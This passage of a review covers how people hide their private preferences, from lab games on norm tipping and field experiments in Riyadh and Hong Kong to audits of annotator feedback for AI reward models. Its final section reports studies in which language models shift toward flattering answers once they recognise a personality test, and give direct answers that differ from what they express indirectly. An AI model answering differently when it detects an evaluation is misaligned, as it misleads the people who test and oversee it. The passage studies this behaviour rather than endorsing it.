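The developer would not know from this result how to correct its training data. Suppose annotators choose the more cautious answer in 80 per cent of comparisons on some topic, but a list experiment suggests that they privately prefer it in only 65 per cent. At least 15 in 100 comparisons are then wrong, but the developer doesn't know which ones. It could lower the scores of all cautious answers on that topic, but this would also penalise those that annotators sincerely preferred. Running a list experiment on each pair of answers would take thousands of annotators per pair, and developers usually have only a few.

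Randomized response would be more useful for training. Each annotator could secretly reverse her choice with a probability of one quarter, for example by tossing two coins and reversing it if both land heads. If 27 per cent privately prefer answer A, as in the earlier worked example, about 38.5 per cent of the recorded ratings will favour it. The developer knows how often people reverse their choices, so it can recover the true share as (0.385 − 0.25)/0.5, or 27 per cent. To train a reward model on such ratings, it would replace the Bradley–Terry formula with:

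P(recorded rating favours A) = 0.25 + 0.5σ(r(A) − r(B))

The developer still wouldn't know whether any particular rating was sincere, but the reward model could learn the right scores from many ratings. In this example, it would need nearly five times as many for the same precision. Annotators would also have to trust the procedure, which is easier with their own coins than with the client's software. The coins protect individual ratings better than they protect an annotator's overall habits, because after a thousand ratings a client could estimate how often that annotator prefers blunt answers to within about 6 percentage points.

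The Bayesian truth serum would require many annotators to judge the same pair and predict one another's choices. That is too expensive for most training data but feasible for a small set of sensitive prompts. The predictions would also show whether annotators misjudge what their colleagues choose. But the client could still see each annotator's answers, so the payments would have to outweigh whatever annotators feared from the client.

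Separating people's names from their answers may be simpler. Blair and colleagues note that secret ballots and questionnaires without an interviewer can reduce bias without adding noise. An AI interviewer also removes the human listener, but someone can still read the transcript. For annotation, an independent organisation could delete worker IDs before passing the ratings to the developer. The developer would then have an ordinary label for every comparison, but could no longer trace careless work to a particular worker.

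## Experiments on conformity and on revealing hidden opinion

Surveys, even list experiments, can only estimate what people privately want. In a laboratory, an experimenter can set what each player wants by paying more for one choice than another, then count how often players hide it. Outside the laboratory, researchers have told people what their neighbours or fellow students really think and observed what they did next. This information has sometimes changed a group's behaviour greatly, but in other cases it has changed it only slightly, made almost no difference, or led people to stay at home.

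### A norm that outlives its supporters

Duffy and Lafky (2021), in *Social conformity under evolving private preferences*, put 288 students into 24 groups of twelve. In each of 20 rounds, every player chose X or Y. A player who chose the option she privately preferred earned $9 multiplied by the share of the group, herself included, that made the same choice. If she chose the other option, the $9 was replaced by either $3 or $6.43. This smaller sum measured social pressure, because the closer it was to $9, the less a player lost by going against her own preference to match the majority.

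Everyone began by preferring X. In half the groups, exactly one player switched to preferring Y in each later round, so everyone preferred Y from round 13. In the other half, each later round had a 75 per cent chance of one player switching. The instructions explained the rules to everyone but did not mention opinions or lying. After each round, players saw how many had chosen X and Y, but not how many preferred each. Each group then played the whole game again.

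Suppose one player has come to prefer Y while the other eleven still choose X. Choosing Y would earn her 75 cents. Choosing X would earn her $3 under weak pressure and $6.43 under strong pressure, so she hides her preference. If four players who prefer Y choose it together under weak pressure, each earns $3 and would get only $2.25 by going back to X. Under strong pressure, six must choose Y together for none of them to gain by going back. Once nine players choose Y under weak pressure, or seven under strong pressure, those who still prefer X earn more by pretending to prefer Y.

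These calculations show when open disagreement can last, but not whether it will start. Nobody gains by moving alone, so a group could stay with X forever.

| Pressure | How preferences changed | Choices that hid a preference | Rounds until a quarter chose Y | Further rounds until all did | Groups that never switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | One player a round | 9 per cent | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0 of 6 |
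| Strong | One player a round | 24 per cent | 8.6 | 1.2 | 1 of 6 |
| Weak | By chance | 11 per cent | 7.5 | 4.5 | 0 of 6 |
| Strong | By chance | 31 per cent | 9.6 | 2.4 | 1 of 6 |

The rounds are averages for the second game and exclude groups that never switched. Strong pressure delayed the change and then made it faster, as one would expect from the threshold model. It also made groups look more united to anyone who saw only their choices, even though more people were hiding what they wanted. On average, 4.9 per cent of players were in the minority under strong pressure, compared with 9.5 per cent under weak pressure.

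The two groups that never switched chose X almost without exception for all 40 rounds, even when a joint move to Y would have raised each player's earnings from $6.43 to $9. In one of these groups, preferences had changed on the fixed schedule, so every player could work out that all twelve wanted Y. Preference falsification can therefore persist without pluralistic ignorance. These players knew what the others wanted but had no reason to expect them to switch at the same time.

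Uncertainty about preferences made little difference. Groups whose preferences changed by chance switched later, but mainly because their preferences changed more slowly. When Duffy and Lafky compared groups with the same number of players preferring Y, they found no significant difference, though with only six groups in each condition they could have missed a moderate one. The players also knew the odds, so they might be unsure what the majority wanted but could hardly be badly wrong about it. Duffy and Lafky cite a similar experiment by Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy, who did not tell players that preferences would shift halfway through. They found that bad norms were more likely to survive when people were uncertain what others preferred and the pressure was strong.

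### Predicting which groups will tip

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, tried to predict which groups would abandon a norm. Their 1,020 students played in 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each round a computer paired the players at random, and each player chose blue or green. If a pair chose different colours, both players paid a penalty, which was larger for the player whose colour was less popular in the whole group. Everyone started out preferring blue and gradually came to prefer green, and everyone knew this would happen.

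In their model, a player who prefers green will choose it once the share of others doing so reaches her threshold:

f = 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)b/p

Here b is what she gains from her preferred colour, p is the largest possible penalty, and γ is how many rounds sooner she thinks the change would come if she moved. The group's *tipping threshold* is the value of f for someone who thinks her move makes no difference (γ = 0), since even she will follow once that many people have moved.

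In the baseline condition b/p was 0.14, which gives a tipping threshold of 43 per cent. A player will go first only if her own threshold is zero or below, which in this condition means she must believe that going first would speed up the change by about six rounds. If a larger benefit raises b/p to 0.4, the tipping threshold falls to 30 per cent and she need only expect to speed up the change by one and a half rounds. Andreoni and colleagues estimated from the players' behaviour that this expected speed-up, γ, averaged 1.73 rounds, with a standard deviation of 1.91. Those estimates imply that about 1 per cent of players who preferred green would go first in the baseline condition, compared with 55 per cent when the benefit was larger. A moderate change in incentives can therefore change behaviour abruptly. The model predicted that groups would nearly always tip if the threshold was below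 35 per cent and hardly ever if it was much higher.

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43 per cent | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from change | 30 per cent | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23 per cent | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty themselves | 40 per cent on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences in round 14 | 43 per cent | 5 of 6 |
| Information about preferences in other groups | 43 per cent | 4 of 6 |
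| Smaller groups | 43 per cent | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for the earliest movers | 43 per cent | 3 of 6 |
| Faster news of others' choices | 43 per cent | 1 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted the outcome for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows. This is good evidence that thresholds matter, but weaker evidence for the figure of 35 per cent, since the experimenters set no thresholds between 30 and 43.

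Players who could set the penalty for one another made it too high and raised it further as the game went on. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, in *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a later summary, explain that players who still preferred blue began with high penalties to deter defectors. Players who would have liked a change then raised them too, because they wanted to avoid the costs of a messy transition. (The summary counts ten successes among the twelve groups that had a poll or information about preferences, where the original paper has nine.)

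The poll worked even though it didn't change anyone's payoffs and players could already infer from the rules that most of them preferred green by then. The rules had made the shift in preferences *common knowledge* from the start, meaning that everyone knew about it, everyone knew that everyone knew, and so on. The poll gave players a shared moment to state their preferences, and so a reason to expect that others were about to act.

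Giving players faster information about what others were choosing had the opposite effect in most groups. Players made fewer attempts to start a change, apparently because they saw at once that nobody was following them. Rewarding the earliest movers produced instigators in every group, but in half the groups the slightly more cautious players, who did not receive the reward, failed to join them. Instigators tended to tolerate risk and dislike conforming. Most of them would have earned more if the whole group had kept choosing blue.

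### People who enforce what they doubt

In both of these games, social pressure was a sum of money set by a formula. Outside the laboratory it comes from people, some of whom privately reject the norm they defend. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *Unpopular Norms*, studied why people defend norms they reject. They adapted a 1951 experiment in which the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another. People who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake, but when actors had all just given the same wrong answer, participants also answered wrongly 32 per cent of the time.

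Willer and colleagues had fifty-one students taste three cups of non-alcoholic wine. Two cups held the same wine, and the third had added vinegar. Each student first saw the ratings of four other tasters, all simulated by a computer, who praised one of the identical cups and rated the other below the vinegar. Twenty-seven students then rated the cup that the simulated tasters disliked below the identical one they praised. Some of these students may have been guessing, since eleven others preferred the disliked cup.

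A sixth taster, also simulated, disagreed with the majority and gave the two cups the same grade. The students then graded one another's skill as tasters, half of them in secret and half in front of the group. Students who had gone along with the majority graded the dissenter above the other tasters in secret but below them in public. Those who had not gone along favoured the dissenter in both settings. Some of the students who gave the dissenter low grades in public therefore seem to have agreed with him.

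A second experiment replaced the wine with a deliberately meaningless essay by the physicist Alan Sokal, which 76 students believed a Harvard professor had written. On a scale where a D is 1 and an A is 4, students who graded it privately gave it an average of 1.56, while those who graded it after seeing four others praise it gave it 2.73. As in the wine experiment, students who had praised the essay marked down a dissenter in public, but in private they graded him about the same as everyone else.

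In a third experiment, 45 students read about someone who had praised the essay in a group discussion, and guessed how he had rated it anonymously beforehand. They guessed 7.7 out of 10 if he had also given a poor mark to a critic of the essay, and 6.3 if he had graded the critic and a fellow admirer equally. Readers of the letters that condemned Havel may have made the same inference. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan argue in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* that if enforcement does make people look sincere, a norm will have enforcers as long as the group has insecure members with something to prove.

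In a pilot study, however, students ignored simulated tasters who praised vinegar, so people may enforce a norm they doubt but not one they are sure is wrong. That makes it harder to say how false the enforcement was, because some students may have half believed the majority about the wine. Half believing the majority would not explain why they graded the dissenter better in secret, but they might have admired his courage without agreeing with him. The students also risked nothing by criticising him, while people who denounce a colleague or a neighbour may have to face that person again.

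### Telling Saudi men what their neighbours think

The best-known field experiment on correcting a misperception took place in Riyadh in October 2017. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott invited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel, in sessions of about 30 men from the same area. On average, participants knew about half of the others in the room. They answered questions on their phones, and neither the local staff nor the researchers could connect names with answers. Eighty-seven per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three quarters underestimated how many others in the room agreed.

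Few of the men seem to have been pretending to be tolerant. In a later national survey, 82 per cent agreed when asked directly, and a list experiment put support at 80 per cent. Another survey suggests that the men misjudged each other's views because many rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives. Those who rarely discussed it made much larger errors than those who often did.

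The researchers then told a random half of the men how many in their session had actually agreed. Next, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Three to five months later, interviewers called the men to ask whether their wives had looked for work.

| Outcome | Without the information | With the information |
|---|---|---|
| Husband signed his wife up for the service | 23 per cent | 32 per cent |
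| Wife applied for a job outside the home | 6 per cent | 16 per cent |
| Wife had an interview for such a job | 1 per cent | 6 per cent |

Sign-ups rose from 21 to about 33 per cent among men who had underestimated their neighbours' support. They did not change among the other men, which suggests that the men were responding to the correction and not just trying to please the researchers. The effect was as large among men who already supported women's work as in the whole sample. The information is unlikely to have changed these men's views, so it probably made them less afraid of what others would say.

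More wives of informed men also had jobs outside the home, but the difference could have been due to chance, and the study was too small to detect a modest effect. The later figures rely on husbands' reports and are missing about a quarter of the original sample. It is unclear how much of the increase in applications came from a lasting change in beliefs. Months later, informed men still thought that more of their neighbours approved, but more of their wives had also been receiving weekly job listings from the service, which could have led to applications whatever the neighbours thought.

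A second experiment avoids some of these problems. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 women who were interested in a day's work telephoning people from home a choice between that job and interviewing people in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. It first told a random group of the women that 82 per cent of young married men thought women should be allowed to work outside the home. In that group, 33 per cent chose the mall, compared with 18 per cent of the other women. The company's records, which do not rely on self-reports, show that 26 per cent turned up for work there, compared with 15 per cent of the others, though a single day's work is a small commitment.

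*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* repeated the survey questions with male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh. It largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women working, but answers to three questions about how a mother's job affects her family followed a markedly different pattern. This matters for policies that correct such beliefs, because a man may learn that his neighbours think women should be allowed to work and still expect them to disapprove of a mother who does. The survey did not test whether correcting the students' beliefs would change their behaviour.

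### An opinion that many would rather not hear

Bursztyn had tried a related method in 2016 with the economists Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin. Two weeks before the American presidential election, they offered 458 people in eight strongly Republican states a small bonus for authorising a donation to an anti-immigration organisation. They promised some participants complete anonymity and told others that a researcher might contact them about their answers. Of the anonymous participants, 54 per cent authorised the donation, compared with 34 per cent of the others.

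The researchers told the other half of the sample, chosen at random, that Donald Trump was certain to win their state before asking them to choose. Among these people, 47 per cent authorised the donation when the choice was anonymous and 46 per cent when they might be contacted. The news had removed their reluctance to be seen supporting the cause. It had not increased their private support, since the anonymous figure was, if anything, lower than in the first half. When the researchers repeated the exercise after Trump's victory, the gap had also disappeared among people who were not given this information. Each group had little more than a hundred people, so the gaps of 20 points and 1 point each have a margin of error of about 13 points, and the size of the change is quite uncertain.

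The participants learned that a candidate who had campaigned against immigration was popular, not how many people agreed with them about it, and presumably drew their own conclusions about what they could now say. An election result can therefore inform people about public opinion, as a poll would. The experiment also shows that revealing public opinion frees people to express whatever view they were hiding, whether tolerant or not. That view was support for women working in Riyadh and hostility to immigrants in these states.

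### When a bigger crowd keeps people at home

Kuran's model assumes that people become more willing to join a movement as it grows. Cantoni and colleagues tested this assumption in a Hong Kong experiment published in 2019. They asked university students whether they planned to join the pro-democracy march on 1 July 2016 and how many fellow students they expected to go. The day before the march, they told a random group of the students how many actually planned to go. Those who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go, and those who learned that it would be lower became more likely to go.

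This makes sense if the students saw the march as a shared task. One more person adds little to a large crowd, so a student who would rather study can leave the march to others. In a threshold model, safety in numbers outweighs this temptation. But the authorities permitted the annual 1 July march, and marchers in 2016 had much less to fear than those in Leipzig on 9 October 1989, so the result does not show that a bigger crowd would have kept East Germans at home.

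It does show that researchers cannot assume the direction of the effect. It also separates hiding an opinion from not acting on it. A student who skips the march because enough others are going isn't hiding her opinion, and may tell everyone she supports it. Disclosure could make people more candid about a cause and less active in it at the same time.

### Corrections that change little

Some corrections of people's misperceptions about others' opinions have almost no effect. In their 11-country survey, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues also told participants what others really believe about climate change. This made participants slightly more willing to express their own views on the climate, by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, but did not noticeably increase what they did about climate change.

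One likely reason is that few people were hiding their views out of fear. In most places people can say that humans are changing the climate without much risk, and they had underestimated how many others agreed only modestly to begin with. Correcting that error also leaves practical obstacles, such as the price of a train ticket, unchanged. For a Saudi husband who feared his neighbours' contempt, by contrast, that fear was a large part of what had stopped him.

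Learning what other people privately think can reassure someone who worries about losing their respect, but it does little for someone who fears dismissal or arrest, unless it also persuades her that enough others will act to make punishment impractical.

### Why a field experiment can miss a cascade

The Saudi experiment produced a sizeable shift but no visible cascade, though its design could have hidden one. Each informed man read the figures on his own phone without knowing who else had seen them, so they did not become common knowledge, and nobody else could see whether he signed his wife up. In the laboratory games, players watched the group's choices round after round, so each switch could encourage the next.

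The informed and uninformed men in each session came from the same area, so the news could have spread between them. If informed men had later talked to their neighbours, or the neighbours had noticed a wife going out to work, the uninformed men might have followed their example. A comparison of the two groups would then have shown a smaller effect because the news had spread. To detect a cascade, researchers would have to inform some whole neighbourhoods and not others, make the figures public, and keep collecting data long enough to see whether people who never received the information changed too.

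They would also need higher stakes. Duffy and Lafky's players earned about $15 on average, plus a fee for turning up. In the American experiment, people who spoke candidly risked a call from a researcher. A wife's job matters a great deal to a family, but the men's choice in the hotel cost them at most a $5 gift card. People who risk prison might ignore a statistic that would sway a student. Or they might respond more strongly, because they have more to hide and would gain more from finding out that they are not alone. Researchers can hardly expose people to such dangers to find out.

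The longest follow-up in these experiments was five months. By then some Saudi women had applied for jobs, but it was probably too early to learn how many would find and keep one, or how their husbands' neighbours would react to their working.

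## Audits of the human feedback used to train language models

In the laboratory games, the experimenters knew what each player privately wanted. Researchers do not know this about the people who rate AI answers, so they have had to look for signs of trouble in the ratings themselves. In early audits, they treated the ratings as correct and checked reward models against them. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) found that one reward model scored the rejected answer above the chosen one in 26 per cent of its training pairs. A separate language model also disagreed with the annotators unusually often on those pairs. This kind of audit cannot show whether the models or the people were wrong. In later audits, researchers have asked whether the ratings express a preference at all.

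### Two scores for the same answer

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave almost unrelated answers. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*, which come from people who have no opinion but want to be helpful or avoid looking ignorant. A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people may judge a treatment differently when told that 90 per cent of patients survive than when told that 10 per cent die. A developer can learn something about what a person cares about from a constructed preference, but a different wording might have produced a different answer.

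Ghafouri and colleagues looked for preference falsification and pluralistic ignorance in two public datasets. In the first, PRISM, people scored AI models' answers on a 100-point scale. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) describes the participants as 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries. The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI. The scale ran from 0, for a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, for a question about how to traffic children. Most of the requests were deliberately borderline.

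To find near-duplicates, Ghafouri and colleagues used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 out of 1 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same request twice. They called a pair inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by 15 points or more, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 per cent).

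Both figures include differences that may have been justified. In 70 of the 136 PRISM pairs, the prompts were identical but the answers were not. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of them the researchers thought one request was worse than the other. In about 106 of the 240 cases, the annotator rated the worse request more than 15 points higher, which is consistent under the definition in the paper's appendix. In a wider search of PRISM, 55 per cent of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent. That share was almost the same whether the prompts had to be identical or only loosely similar, perhaps because the answers still differed.

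The stricter comparisons are more convincing. The researchers judged three of the PluriHarms pairs to be the same request in different words, yet an annotator's two scores for such a pair differed by more than 30 points 17 per cent of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring its alarms, and 0 to a nearly identical request that involved suppressing its automatic shutdown.

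In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt from the same model differed by at least 15 points. The average difference was 35 points. They sorted the cases by what they thought had caused the difference.

| Judged cause | Cases | Example, with one person's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
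| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Mistake in rating | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that a person who leads an insurrection is not good: 63 and 85 |

The researchers sorted the cases partly by whether they could imagine anyone having a stable view of the content. They could not imagine anyone having one about greetings and thanks, so they classified all 18 of those cases as non-attitudes. They examined only inconsistent ratings, so the table does not show how common non-attitudes are in feedback generally.

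In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly annotators hold their preferences. Fifty people chose between AI answers and then explained their choices. On 200 occasions, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They did not object 91 per cent of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the answer they had rejected. But nine participants who never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. If they had noticed at the time and kept quiet out of deference to the researcher, their silence was closer to self-censorship than to a lack of preference.

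### Removing the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6 per cent of PluriHarms prompts. They repeatedly drew five annotators at random and took a majority vote, with 50 points as the dividing line. According to their appendix, the verdict flipped for 17 of the 150 prompts (11 per cent) when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 prompts when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6 per cent appears to add the two together. The paper does not compare these results with draws from a random half of the annotators, which would also have flipped some verdicts because so many of the requests were borderline.

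This result also uses a different measure of consistency, which does not involve repeated or reworded items. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or finance, and calculated for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the person's scores within the theme ÷ variance expected in a random set of their scores

They interpret a value near 0 as a sign of stable preferences and a value near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. Suppose Ana gives 90 to every request about self-harm and 10 to every request about finance. Her scores don't vary within either theme, so her inconsistency is 0. Ben gives 90 to dangerous requests and 10 to harmless ones, whatever the theme. If each theme contains equal numbers of both, his inconsistency is about 1. A developer who filtered by this measure would keep Ana's ratings and drop Ben's, even though Ben considered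 what each person asked for and Ana noticed only the subject.

The more consistent half of annotators rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable ratings make the pooled judgement too permissive. But annotators who react strongly to any mention of a sensitive subject could also produce this difference.

Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the objection that errors cancel out in a large dataset by arguing that averaging can fail to remove errors that depend on wording or subject, however much data there is. They also reject the explanation that annotators were simply not paying attention, because the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. This is only partly convincing, because someone can pass a check and still be bored by repeated prompts such as "Hello". They argue that testing need not be expensive, since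 repeating 5 per cent of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Some developers may come to rely less on human ratings as they find other ways to check answers, but Ghafouri and colleagues expect ratings to remain important for safety training and personalisation. They accept that nobody yet knows how common these problems are across the industry, or whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

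### Consistent but insincere annotators

Repeating and rewording questions can reveal unstable answers, but not insincere answers that are stable. An annotator might privately find blunt answers about religion more useful but always mark them down because she thinks the client would disapprove. She would mark the blunt answer down again if she saw the same pair a week later or if someone reworded the prompt, and her ratings on related subjects would fit the pattern because they follow the same norm. An auditor using these tests would conclude that her preference is genuine.

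Ghafouri and colleagues also list predicting behaviour as a sign that a preference is genuine. This test might expose an annotator who misreports her preferences, but only if researchers could see what she chose when she thought nobody would find out, and feedback datasets rarely record this. They acknowledge that consistent ratings can be invalid, but they describe an annotator who consistently interprets a word such as "helpful" in an unusual way.

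Annotators who fear having their work rejected, or who habitually guess what the client wants, could be consistently insincere. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) cites a survey in which 94 per cent of crowdworkers had had work rejected or gone unpaid. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) quotes instructions that told workers, "We value your individual opinion and review each result". Those workers were labelling sensor data, so the client could reasonably expect one right answer. Annotators who also guessed what the client wanted on questions about religion or immigration would give very consistent ratings, but those ratings might not reflect their own views.

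Filtering for consistency could therefore make insincere ratings more influential. Suppose 15 of 100 annotators always give sensitive requests a harm score of 90 because it seems the respectable thing to do. The other 85 answer candidly, averaging 50 with some variation from day to day. The overall average is 56. If a developer keeps only the 50 most consistent annotators, all 15 insincere ones remain, along with 35 candid ones, and the average rises to 62. The annotators who were kept average 12 points higher than those who were dropped, close to the difference in PluriHarms. The consistent PluriHarms annotators were not necessarily insincere, since careful people may really see more harm, but a developer could not distinguish the two explanations using the ratings alone.

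*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) raises the related concern that developers could abuse methods for "correcting" feedback to remove answers they find inconvenient. A consistency filter can have a similar effect even if developers have no bad intentions.

### Pooling judgements made under different norms

Communities also differ in what they consider respectable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in Malaysia with 20 evaluators from Malay, Chinese, Indian and East Malaysian indigenous backgrounds. For each of 107 prompts about Malaysian life, three evaluators judged three AI answers. They could accept any number of answers and gave a short reason for each decision.

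For 85 of the prompts, or 79 per cent, at least two of the evaluators accepted two or more of the same answers. For a prompt about using Malay in a private company, for example, all three accepted practical advice about office norms, and two also accepted an answer about the tension between office norms and national identity. If a developer trained a model only on the most popular answer, the other would be lost. Chua and colleagues call this *preference-validity compression*, meaning that training reduces several answers, each acceptable under some legitimate norm, to one.

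The 79 per cent figure shows that people will often accept several answers, but not that the answers reflect different norms. Evaluators accepted 65 per cent of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The evaluators' written reasons are better evidence of different norms, though the paper discusses only a few examples. Compression is also milder in an ordinary reward model, which scores every answer instead of discarding all but one. Most of the loss occurs when further training pushes the language model towards the highest score.

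Pooling can still produce a position that few people hold. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians, who were split 49 to 48 between keeping privileges for Malays and indigenous groups and treating everyone equally. Among young Malays, 73 per cent wanted to keep the privileges, while 65 per cent of East Malaysians in the survey wanted equal treatment. A reward model trained only on the pooled result would treat the two positions as about equally popular, which is wrong for both groups. If people in each group had also given the answer their community approves of, the pooled data would average two public preferences, and the disagreement between the groups would misleadingly look like evidence of candour.

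The Malaysian evaluators were instructed to give their personal judgement, but also to say whether each answer was acceptable "in the Malaysian context". One evaluator could answer with a personal opinion and another with a second-order belief about what Malaysians would tolerate. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale find a similar ambiguity in ordinary comparisons between two answers, because annotators cannot indicate whether they are expressing a personal preference or a view of the public good.

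### An experiment on who can see the ratings

No published study seems to have varied who can see people's ratings of AI answers, or compared public and private ratings of the same answers. The closest is *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), in which participants played the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split some money, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing. Participants who thought their decisions would train an AI rejected unfair offers more often, even when it cost them money. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the researchers did not ask participants about their motives, and Kool thought they might simply have been following a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The study shows that people behave differently when they know they are training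 an AI, but not whether it matters who can see their decisions.

A direct test would randomly assign annotators to two groups. In the observed group, the client would see each annotator's name next to their ratings and could ask about the ratings. In the anonymous group, an independent organisation would remove all identifying information before the client saw the ratings. Both groups would know that their ratings would train an AI, and would get the same pay and the same instruction to give their own opinion.

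Everyone would rate the same two kinds of answer pairs. In norm-laden pairs, one answer would be more respectable, such as a cautious reply about immigration paired with a blunt one. In neutral pairs, annotators might choose the clearer of two summaries of a bus timetable. Suppose the observed group chose the respectable answer in 55 per cent of norm-laden pairs and the anonymous group did so in 40 per cent, while their choices in neutral pairs differed by only 2 points. The 15-point gap would then be hard to attribute to observed annotators reading more carefully. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 20 points in individual annotators' shares of respectable choices, the margin of error on that gap would be about 2.5 points.

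Some pairs should appear twice, to test whether filtering for consistency favours ratings shaped by observation. It would if observed annotators both chose the respectable answer more often and repeated their choices more reliably. After rating, annotators should also guess what the others chose, which would show whether they had misjudged one another.

The researchers would then train a reward model on each group's ratings, starting from the same language model. They should compare the gaps between the models' scores as well as how often each model predicts the chosen answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) set a precedent for this kind of comparison by changing how people expressed their preferences and comparing what was learned from them. When Wu reversed 10 per cent of the labels in a dataset, a reward model's accuracy fell by less than one point.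 Reversing 30 per cent of the labels did far more damage when they came from the closest pairs, where social pressure would probably also change the most choices. Training several models on random halves of the anonymous ratings would show how much the scores vary by chance.

If the two groups' ratings did not differ, the annotators might have felt no pressure, or the anonymous group might not have believed the promise of anonymity. Asking the annotators afterwards who they thought could see their ratings would help distinguish these explanations. Volunteers on a research platform have less to lose than contractors who depend on one client for their income, so a small effect among volunteers would not rule out a larger one among contractors.

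## Tests of whether language models reproduce public answers

No one has yet trained reward models on observed and anonymous ratings, so the available evidence comes from finished models and is indirect. Researchers have given models questionnaires written for people, to see whether the answers lean towards what sounds respectable. They have also put copies of a model into simulated groups, to see whether the copies go along with a norm they have been told to dislike.

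### Personality tests for models

People who take a personality test often describe themselves as kinder and calmer than they are. To test whether language models do the same, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave several models a 100-item questionnaire on extraversion, openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, and varied how many questions they asked at once. When they asked GPT-4 one question at a time, its neuroticism score on the five-point scale was 2.87. When they asked twenty at a time, that score fell to 2.02, and its scores on the other four traits, which are more flattering, rose. The average shift was 1.2 human standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to above about 88 per cent of it.

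Salecha and colleagues think that models change their answers when the context shows that they are taking a personality test. Given five random questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source more than 90 per cent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a test changed its answers about as much as showing it five questions at once. Recognition can't fully explain the changes, because Claude 3 also recognised the test, yet with ten questions at once the answers of its two versions shifted by only 0.3 and 0.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 for GPT-4.

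It also isn't clear that the one-question answers were the candid ones. GPT-4's scores in that condition ranged from 2.87 to 3.64, near the middle of the scale, where non-committal answers would also fall. People have a temperament they can misreport, but a model may have nothing comparable. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that tuning makes models' self-descriptions more stable, but that these descriptions don't reliably match the models' behavior.

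Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, told nine newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to answer as 50 invented people, first honestly and then to make a good impression. When the models rated one statement at a time, all 45 combinations of model and trait shifted significantly towards the flattering end. When they had to choose between two equally flattering statements, only 4 of the 45 shifted significantly. The models can therefore give more respectable answers on request, and making the options equally respectable mostly prevents this. These results don't show how often models give such answers without being asked.

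In *Hidden Topics*, Chupilkin (2026) ran list experiments on language models, asking how many statements in a list they agreed with. Each list had four statements about science, and some lists added one of four sensitive statements, such as "Torture can sometimes be justified." Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed none of the sensitive statements when asked directly for a yes or no, but adding any of them to the list raised its count. Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly, except that it also endorsed mass surveillance directly. GPT-5 endorsed surveillance both directly and in the list experiment, and showed almost no sign of endorsing the others. Adding an obviously false placebo statement, that the Sun rises in the West, did not affect any model's count.

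Chupilkin interprets the gaps as hidden approval, but the lists did not hide the models' answers. Two of the four science statements were plainly true and two plainly false, so a count of three reveals agreement with the fifth statement. A likelier explanation is that a direct question about torture triggers a trained refusal to endorse it, while a counting task does not. This would still matter to developers, because a model's direct answers would poorly predict what it produces in other tasks. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, cites a similar finding about hedonism, which models avoided claiming as a value when describing themselves directly but expressed under indirect prompts.

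### Models' answers compared with people's

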